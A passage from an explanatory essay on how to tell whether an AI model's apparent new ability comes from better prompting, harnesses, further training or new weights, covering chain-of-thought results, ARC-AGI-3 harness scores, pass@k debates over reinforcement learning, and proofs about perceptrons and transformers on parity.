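| GPT-3 objects to nonsense after seeing examples | The prompt | The same model could do it |
| AI Dungeon gives the wanted answer after twenty tries | The random draws | The system could produce the answer, but not reliably |
| GPT-3 answers the questions that GPT-2 failed | The weights | Nothing certain about GPT-2 |
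| "GPT-3" stops explaining the price of krill | Probably the weights | Nothing certain about the 2020 model |

Someone who remembers only that "people fixed GPT-3's mistakes with better prompts" will credit all four episodes to prompting, although only the first is a clear example of it.

### A better prompt and the same weights

One trick people discovered in 2020 turned out to work very widely. The *'GPT non-fiction' directory*, an index on Branwen's website, lists a tip from that year to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Researchers later studied a more systematic version called chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

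Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, measured how much chain-of-thought prompting helped. From BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, they chose 23 on which no model in the earlier BIG-Bench results had beaten the average human rater. They called this set BIG-Bench Hard. The tests include tracking objects that people swap with each other and working out whether a nested logical expression is true.

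Each model received three examples per task. In one condition the examples contained only questions and answers, and in the other they also contained the reasoning. Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code, averaged 56.6% with answers alone and 73.9% with reasoning. The average human rater scored 67.7%. Codex beat the average rater on 5 of the 23 tasks with answers alone and on 17 with reasoning.

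Since the weights stayed the same, this is very good evidence that the answer-only prompt had hidden some of Codex's ability. It is better evidence than most from the 2020 exchange, because Suzgun and colleagues ran both conditions on complete sets of questions instead of looking for single successes. But Codex did worse with written reasoning on a few tasks, including one about what caused an event.

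Even this result can be misattributed. Suzgun and colleagues chose the 23 tasks because earlier models had not beaten the average rater on any of them. A writer could truthfully say that the count rose from 0 to 17, then credit the whole increase to chain-of-thought prompting. But Codex beat the average rater on 5 tasks without writing out any reasoning, so the prompt accounts for the increase from 5 to 17, and the first five are probably due more to the newer model.

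Smaller models in the same study gained little from writing out their reasoning, and sometimes did worse when they did. How much a prompt helps can depend on the model, so a good result with a new model doesn't show how much the same prompt would have helped an old one.

### Testing both models both ways

The way to separate the two influences is to test each model under each elicitation. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Suppose the testers write 100 new timetable puzzles and get these scores (invented, like the models):

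| | Old elicitation: answer only | New elicitation: room for working |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 (old model) | 10% | 25% |
| Heron 3 (new model) | 60% | 80% |

People arguing in public usually have only two of these numbers, the 10% from the original test and the 80% from the new model's launch. Anyone who wants to blame the original tester can attribute as much of the 70-point gap to prompting as they like.

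The four cells together show that only the rise from 10% to 25% bears on what Heron 2 could do. The original test understated Heron 2's performance by 15 percentage points, but this doesn't show that Heron 2 "could do it all along", since a model that gets three puzzles in four wrong isn't solving them reliably. If "reliably" means solving 80% of the puzzles, the claim that Heron 2 fails under every affordable elicitation method has withstood another test.

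Dividing the 70 points between model and elicitation is less straightforward:

- If the tester improves the elicitation first and then changes the model, elicitation adds 15 points and the model adds 55.
- If the tester changes the model first, the model adds 50 points and elicitation adds 20.

Both divisions are correct. They differ because the new elicitation helps Heron 3 more than Heron 2, and the size of that difference is the interaction:

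(80 − 60) − (25 − 10) = 5 points.

These five points depend on having both the new model and the new elicitation, so there is no reason to credit one more than the other. Some people split them evenly, which brings the model's total to 52.5 points and elicitation's to 17.5. This split is a convention, and reporting it as a discovery about Heron 2 would be misleading.

Whether better prompting helps a newer model more than an older one can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. With the new prompting, Heron 2's odds of solving a puzzle rise from 1:9 to 1:3 (10% to 25%), and Heron 3's rise from 3:2 to 4:1 (60% to 80%). Heron 3 gains more in percentage points, but Heron 2 gains more in odds, which are multiplied by 3 for Heron 2 and by about 2.7 for Heron 3. A claim that new models "respond better to prompting" should therefore include the raw scores.

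The estimated 5-point interaction could also be due to chance. If each cell used its own random sample of 100 puzzles, the interaction's standard error would be about 8 points. Heron 2's 15-point rise would have a standard error of about 5 points, which makes it fairly convincing. Testers can get more precise comparisons by using the same puzzles in every cell.

### The missing score on ARC-AGI-3

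Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, rose sharply in 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the highest scorer at the March release, with 0.50%. (The first reports put it at 0.25%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.) By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

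These percentages aren't the share of games that a model finished. For each level that a player completes, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number that a typical successful human tester took. There is a cap on the credit for beating the human. A player who takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one who takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number, which would earn 4%. So a model that finished every level very slowly could still end up with a score of about 4%, and someone who read only the score might think it had failed nearly all of them.

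The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's 99.9%, published the same day, came from the more generous harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. In a crossed table, the scores on the semi-private games look like this:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none found |
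| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both harnesses, and the organisation has promised to report both from now on, so scores for older models may yet appear. Without them, nobody can say how much the second harness would have helped Opus 4.6. If x is its missing score, the interaction is

(99.9 − 62.7) − (x − 0.5) = 37.7 − x.

The published scores are consistent with x being either 1% or 60%. At 1%, the adapter would have barely helped the old model, and the interaction would be 36.7 points. At 60%, the original test would have badly understated Opus 4.6's ability, and the interaction would be −22.3 points.

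If the Standard harness stayed much the same between March and September, the first column shows that changing the model added 62.2 points without any help from the adapter. In that case, a better harness can't explain the whole improvement. The result also shows that language models can play these games, but not whether the March models could.

The second column also has a problem, because the adapter relies on features that a model's developer provides. Opus 4.6 would need Anthropic's version rather than the one OpenAI's models used. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol would be a cleaner comparison with Astra, since the two models share a developer and can use the same features.

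Even Astra's own two scores involve more than a change of harness. The 62.7% came from its "max" reasoning setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize gives the scores at every setting, which makes it possible to hold the setting fixed:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
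| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter raised a single model's score by anywhere from 36 to 81 points, so adding any one of these differences to Opus 4.6's score would be a rash way to estimate the missing cell.

### What other harnesses did for older models

There is some evidence about older models with richer harnesses, mostly from the public games. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a model run Python code to search its own history of moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game, TR87, without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. If the harness counts as elicitation, better elicitation took the same model from failure to near-complete success on the TR87 variant, but the BP35 result is a good reason not to assume the same would happen on other games.

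OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to the missing comparison, because its changes to the harness were much like the adapter's. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, but this was on the public games, which are easier, as its 7.8% on the semi-private games suggests. With the same changes, Sol might score much lower than 38.3% on the semi-private games.

Companies have since reported even higher scores. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lists a run in which Sol scored 96.15% on the public games with another harness. NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels and scored 100% inside AVO, an agent system with its own memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. NVIDIA's introduction says AVO took Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. But the 30% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which used a different reasoning setting and harness, and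 NVIDIA itself warns later that the two numbers don't measure what AVO contributed.

The public games are also a poor guide because anyone can study them. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Nobody has suggested that Agno or NVIDIA did that, but people who build a harness can learn from the public games what kind of help a model needs. Some of the resulting score is then due to the builders rather than the model.

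François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, gave a sensible rule for which harnesses and settings to allow in a reply to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and summaries meet these conditions. If an old model scored higher with them, that would be good evidence that the original harness had lowered its score.

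The claim that "older models could already do this" so far has real support for Sol on the public games. For Opus 4.6, it has support on TR87 but none on BP35, and whether it holds on the semi-private games is still an open question.

### One product name and several models

A crossed design assumes that the tester knows which model is in each row. This can be hard to know for commercial products, because a company may replace a product's weights without changing its name or web page. A user who tries a better prompt in June on a question the product got wrong in March may be giving it to a different model. If the answer improves, the user will naturally credit the prompt.

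In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed how large such changes could be. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered to programmers under separate dated names. In their first draft, they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

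Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always says "prime" would therefore score 100%, and one that always says "not prime" would score zero. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always said "prime" and the June version nearly always said "not prime". Neither version was much good at telling which numbers were prime, so GPT-4 had changed its usual guess without losing an ability.

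They found a similar problem with a programming test. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if the whole text wouldn't run, without removing the marks to check whether the code was correct. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers to the test of prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% by the June version.

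The reply makes any change in a product's score harder to interpret. If GPT-3.5's jump from 7.4% to 86.8% had come with a new prompt, it would have looked like a big success for prompting. It actually came with new weights, and it probably involved little or no new skill at recognising primes. To rule out such mistakes, a tester needs the exact version of the model and a test on which a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

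Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because both versions were still available, but old versions eventually get withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew Codex from general use in 2023 and shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the main result on BIG-Bench Hard or try a new prompt on the 157 questions from 2020. They can mark the saved answers again, but they can't find out how the model would have answered a different prompt. Only OpenAI could test that, if it has kept the weights.

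Almost nobody can now check the claim that those models could have done the task with modern prompting. A tester may use a surviving model of similar size and age as a stand-in, but the result then depends on how alike the two models are. Models whose weights anyone can download don't have this problem, as long as someone keeps a copy. For the rest, the best time to fill in the missing cell is while the old and new models are both on sale. For Heron 2, that would mean running the puzzles once more, with room for working, before the company switches the model off.

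## Whether further training reveals an ability or creates one

To compare an old model with a new one, a tester has to tell them apart, which can be hard because developers often make a new model by training an old one a little further. InstructGPT, for example, was GPT-3 with some extra training. People who think this training taught it to follow instructions will call it a successor. Others may think GPT-3 had already learned the skill in pretraining and the extra training only brought it out, much as a good prompt would.

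Suppose the makers of Heron 2 go back to its base model, the checkpoint they had at the end of pretraining, and train three copies of it in different ways:

- *Formatting*: a few hundred examples show the model how to put its answer on a line of its own. None of them involves trains.
- *Instruction tuning*: thousands of requests with good replies teach the model to answer a question instead of, say, continuing it with more questions.
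- *Reinforcement learning*: the model practises on puzzles whose answers a program can check, and learns to write out long working first. The result is a reasoning model.

All three copies then solve timetable puzzles that the base model failed. Whether this shows that the base model had the ability depends on how much a model can change and still count as the same one.

### Four criteria for sameness

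The strictest criterion counts two models as the same only if their weights are identical, which fits Harding and Sharadin's way of telling models apart. All three copies are new models under this criterion. Anyone with access to the weights can apply it without dispute. But it can imply that the formatting examples created an ability to find routes, which would be an odd thing to say if the base model had found the right routes and lost marks only for their layout.

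Another criterion is how much computing power the extra training takes compared with pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. It took about 0.31% for InstructGPT and 0.01% for WebGPT, which learnt to answer questions with a web browser. Such a small amount of training may still have taught the model a lot.

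However, the compute used in further training is a poor measure of how much a model learns from it. Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much more pretraining a model would need to match each improvement. Matching InstructGPT's gain in following instructions would take more than 3,900 times as much, but InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language tests. The percentage also depends on the amount of text in pretraining. Training on the same examples might take 1% of the pretraining compute for one model and 0.01% for another of the same size pretrained on a hundred times as much text. These estimates predate the current reasoning models, so they don't show how much compute reinforcement learning takes now.

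The cost of further training is more useful for judging how easily someone could give a model an ability it doesn't yet show. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that safety tests before a release may need to account for what the model could do after cheap further training.

Another question is whether the new data teach the task. The formatting examples clearly don't. Instruction tuning might, if some of the requests involve planning a journey. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model receives puzzles and scores but no worked solutions. Training data can also teach every part of a task without including the whole task.

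The remaining criterion is whether the base model already produces correct answers at some rate. This seems to me the closest to what people mean by "it could do it all along", because the evidence comes from the base model itself. But someone has to decide what rate is high enough.

| Criterion | Formatting | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | New model | New model | New model |
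| Cost relative to pretraining | Same model | Same model, going by InstructGPT | Depends on the training run and the cut-off |
| Whether the data teach the task | Same model | Depends on the examples | Unclear: no worked solutions, but plenty of practice |
| Whether the base model already succeeds | Same model, if only the layout was wrong | Same model for tasks it could do with a suitable prompt | Depends on the success rate and the threshold |

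The criteria disagree most about reinforcement learning, which is also where researchers have argued most about whether training adds abilities.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. With GRPO, a common algorithm, it works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
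2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests.
3. The algorithm compares each reward r_i with the others in the group and calculates an "advantage", A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable, and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable.
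5. The updated model attempts more problems, and the process repeats.

If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group.

A model trained with reinforcement learning has to stumble on a right answer before it can learn from it, which is a good reason to doubt that such training can create abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning give no useful signal.

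### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether a base model ever stumbles on a right answer, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. In practice, nobody knows p, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate

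pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Training can raise a model's average pass@k at k = 1 and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

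### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME, a difficult American competition, and drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem.

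The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues saw the same trend in programming and in problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

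They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at several stages. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Test | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (821 test problems), pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| Omni-MATH, pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, pass@1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

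The rise in pass@1 was very large, while the differences at k = 256 were mostly small. The base model didn't always lead at large k, since the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500 after 150 steps. The clearest loss was on Omni-MATH between steps 150 and 450. Overall, training added little coverage in this experiment, and longer training reduced it.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

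Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of these trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it stayed well ahead of its base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion of ability when training brings in solutions from outside.

Later work gives some reasons to expect the curves to cross. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models this training as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share. It proves that once strategies are specialised enough, any update that raises pass@1 must make the model worse at some problem. If the hardest problems are among those that get worse, the base model scores higher at large k. The proof depends on these assumptions, so it doesn't show that the curves must cross in every training run.

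### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right with probability 0.001. Its pass@1000 is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A model that really solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets the same score as the random program. With 1,024 tries per problem, the number Yue and colleagues used for their AIME curves, the random program would answer about 19 of the 30 problems correctly. That is as many as the trained model solved, and not far below the base model's 23. Nobody could tell from these totals alone how much mathematics either model had done.

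Yue and colleagues knew about this problem. They asked the base model for answers without reasoning, and removed the AIME questions that it sometimes got right this way, but rarely enough to suggest guessing. The curves for the remaining 18 questions looked much the same as before. They then read the solutions to the hardest of these questions. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, and the trained model had at least one to four of six.

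The check works because repeated random guesses are quite likely to match the answer eventually, but a lucky guess is extremely unlikely to come with a valid derivation. Tests serve much the same purpose in programming, since a random program almost never passes them. However, six problems is a very small sample, and even a valid solution may come from memory if the problem was in the training data.

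*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces c, the number of samples with a correct answer, with d, the number in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to a problem, and three have the right answer but only one of those has valid reasoning. Its pass@100 is about 27%, while its CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

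Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct as well as the final answer, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially good evidence because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The trained model did no better on Minerva, which includes many physics questions, and the difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks.

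There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used another language model as a judge. The judge checked each solution several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge's mistakes could still affect the result in either direction. If it accepted 5% of bad arguments, a base model that reached the right answer to a problem 50 times through bad arguments would have a 92% chance of having at least one accepted, which would make the trained model's lead look smaller. But if the judge rejected valid solutions because they were short or untidy, the base model would look worse than it was.

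The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Yue and colleagues showed that a base model can produce valid solutions to some very hard problems. Wen and colleagues found that their base model did so for fewer problems than its trained version.

### How much one word can do

Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning can come from better eliciting what the base model can already do. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%, and the trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with the same word, its pass@1 rose to 13.23%, which is about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, without any change to its weights.

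They then let the base model write most of each solution but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and brought the score to 18.44%, nearly all of the gain. The result doesn't show that the base model could almost solve these problems by itself, because the method runs the trained model at every step to find out where to intervene. Similarly, a weak chess player would win many more games if a grandmaster overruled one move in 25, but that wouldn't show that the weak player could have won them alone.

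Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain by exaggerating the base model's existing preferences, which made probable solutions even more probable. This helped a little on easier problems but did not consistently improve results on AIME. At least in this set-up, the training seems to have done more than strengthen preferences the base model already had.

### Combining skills the base model has

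The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from tasks that need several steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that errors compound over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that succeeds 30% of the time at each of five independent steps completes the whole task only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate at each step to 70%, the model completes the task 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. Getting better at steps it could already do thus lets the model solve a task that had looked impossible.

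To test this, Wang and colleagues invented symbolic puzzles, some based on knitting instructions and others on a simplified Enigma machine. They used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterward, and these tasks averaged about 60%. Llama and Gemma models also got noticeably worse at some operations they had done well before.

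Most of the starting models already had instruction tuning, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do from pretraining alone. Failing 128 times also doesn't show that a model can never succeed. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Some of the tasks that Wang and colleagues call newly possible might therefore have counted as solvable with the larger number of attempts that Yue and colleagues used.

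Other experiments point to a similar effect:

- *Number puzzles.* *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed one pattern of arithmetic, A/B+C, and everything built on it from a model's training puzzles. The base model could write expressions of this form, but very rarely for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, it learnt to produce the missing patterns.
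- *Simulation programs.* In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model went from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of features that it hadn't seen together in training, such as a moving box with gravity. It stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.
- *Command-line tasks.* *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 low-level skills. Those that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and the training seemed mainly to change how the model selected and combined skills.

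In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) controlled what small models knew before reinforcement learning. The tasks used two operations on a five-digit string, one that moved the first digit to the end and one that added three to the first digit. After supervised training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters could do each operation perfectly, but it solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model never found a complete solution to learn from. When Qu first gave the model 100 worked examples of combined problems, 6.4% of its attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%.

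A Gemma model also began with no successes in 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but it averaged 47.6% after reinforcement learning. Qu found in the training logs that the original model could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

Qu argues, I think correctly, that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities until we specify what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes solves the whole problem, training can make it succeed more often. If it can do each part but hardly ever combines them, training may teach it to combine them, provided that it occasionally succeeds. If it can't do a necessary part, rewards for complete solutions will usually give it nothing to learn from.

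The length and variety of training may also matter. ProRL, a method Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to let reinforcement learning run for much longer. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this penalty eventually dominates and training stalls, so ProRL regularly replaces the starting point with a recent version of the model. Each replacement lets the model move further from its base, which makes it harder to see the whole process as elicitation.

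Liu and colleagues claim in their title that ProRL expands the limits of a model's reasoning, and they suspect that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too early. But Wen and colleagues report that Liu's team also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. Longer training alone is probably not enough, since the model Yue and colleagues trained lost more coverage the longer they trained it.

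### What the results imply for a denial

Suppose a critic says that a base model can't do some task, and researchers then sample the model many times and check its reasoning. The table shows what each result would mean.

| Result | What it means for "the base model can't do this" |
|---|---|
| The base model gives valid solutions at or above the agreed rate | Refutes it |
| It gives valid solutions, but below that rate | Leaves it true for single attempts. Refutes it if the set-up allows many attempts and can pick out a correct one reliably |
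| It gives right answers, but only with invalid reasoning | Leaves it standing, because luck could explain the answers |
| It fails all k attempts, and the trained version succeeds | Supports it for that prompt: the success rate is probably below 3/k. The new success bears on broader denials about the method |
| It gives valid solutions at the agreed rate, and the trained version fails | Refutes it, although a test of the trained version alone would have missed the ability |

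If a model fails all k attempts at a task, a standard rule of thumb is that its success rate is below about 3/k, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, the rate is probably below 0.3%, but a different prompt might still do better. The model's success after further training counts against "language models can't do this" only if a reasoning model is still a language model.

The last row matters when a company releases only the trained version of a model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes problems that a base model can occasionally solve but its trained version no longer solves. Someone who tested only the trained version could wrongly conclude that pretraining never produced the ability to solve them.

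### Choosing a threshold first

Some of the disagreement about reinforcement learning is over what it means to say that a model "can" solve a problem, and it could persist even if both sides agreed on every measurement. Suppose a base model has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem with valid reasoning, and training raises this to 60%. In 1,024 attempts, the base model would probably succeed at least once (95%), so Yue and colleagues would say that training had only made an existing ability easier to find. In 128 attempts, it would probably fail every time (68%), so Wang and colleagues would say that training had created an ability.

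Wang and colleagues state explicit thresholds. A model lacks an ability if it fails all 128 attempts, has it if at least one attempt in eight succeeds, and is in a transitional state if its results fall in between. Qu recommends choosing the thresholds before training starts and then checking whether different ones would change the conclusion. Someone who waits for the results can nearly always find a threshold that classifies the base model as able or unable, whichever suits their argument.

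The right threshold depends on the use. A programmer with a good set of tests may be happy with one working program in 1,000 attempts, because the tests will find it. A traveller who asks Heron 2 for the quickest route gets only one answer, so a success rate of one in 1,000 is no use to them.

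## What can establish a limit on a whole method

A failed test concerns one model, but some claims about whole methods have better evidence. Mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of network can't do certain tasks, whatever their weights. Experimenters can also train many networks, changing one part of the method at a time. The most common evidence, and usually the weakest, is a failure that recurs in new models despite efforts to fix it.

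### The perceptron and XOR

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early learning machine, the perceptron. Its simplest version is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ computes XOR only if it meets four requirements:

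| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. This contradicts the last requirement, that w₁ + w₂ must not be greater than t. No weights meet all four requirements, so more data or computing power can't help.

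A second layer solves the problem. Let neurons A and B both receive the inputs, and let C receive the outputs of A and B:

- A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means that at least one input is 1.
- B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means that both are.
- C outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5.

If exactly one input is 1, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so C outputs 1. If both inputs are 1, A and B cancel out, and if both are 0, neither fires, so C outputs 0 in both cases. The proof about the single neuron is still correct, but it applies only to one layer, and this network has two.

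Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on a whole class of machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Each machine takes as input an image made of black and white points. It has a set of detectors, each connected to some of the points, and a final neuron that takes a weighted vote of the detectors. Training changes only the weights of the vote. They proved that computing parity, which means telling whether the number of black points is odd or even, requires at least one detector connected to every point in the image. XOR is the case with two points. They also proved that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to tell, in images of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece.

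Minsky and Papert had no theorems establishing limits on machines with several trainable layers. Instead, they offered "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

Many people later remembered the judgment as if it were one of the theorems. For *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people who had taken part in the dispute. In what he calls the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers sensibly abandoned them. Olazaran argues that the proofs alone didn't settle the matter. Researchers already knew that more layers could overcome the limits, but they had no good way to train such networks and disagreed about whether anyone would find one. In 1986 David Rumelhart,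 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and used it to train one to compute XOR.

In this case, people overgeneralised a failure shown by a theorem rather than a test. The theorem proved a very strong limit on one kind of machine, which may have made it easier to believe that a different kind had a similar limit.

### Parity and transformers

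Parity came up again when researchers began to prove theorems about transformers. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn considered a transformer with a fixed number of layers that reads a string of 0s and 1s and must immediately tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

One of Hahn's proofs concerns "hard" attention, in which each part of the attention mechanism uses only the position with the highest score. He showed that in a long enough string, fixing some of the symbols can make the output depend on only a few of the others. Parity still depends on all the symbols that weren't fixed, so the transformer must get some long strings wrong.

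Real transformers use "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, and Hahn's result for them is weaker. In a string of length n, changing one symbol changes the final output by at most some constant divided by n, provided the rest of the network can't magnify small differences without limit. But changing any symbol from 0 to 1 changes the parity. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore get closer as the strings get longer, and the model's probabilities approach fifty-fifty.

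David Chiang and Peter Cholak replied in 2022 with *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. They pointed out that two outputs can be very close and still fall on the right sides of the dividing line. They then worked out weights for a small transformer with soft attention that gets parity right for strings of any length. Simplified a little, it handles the string 11000 like this:

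1. One layer averages the symbols, which gives the share of 1s. Here that is 2/5, or 0.4.
2. Each position i compares this share with i/n. Position 2 matches, because 2/5 is also 0.4.
3. The next layer finds out whether the matching position is odd or even. Two is even, so the parity is 0.

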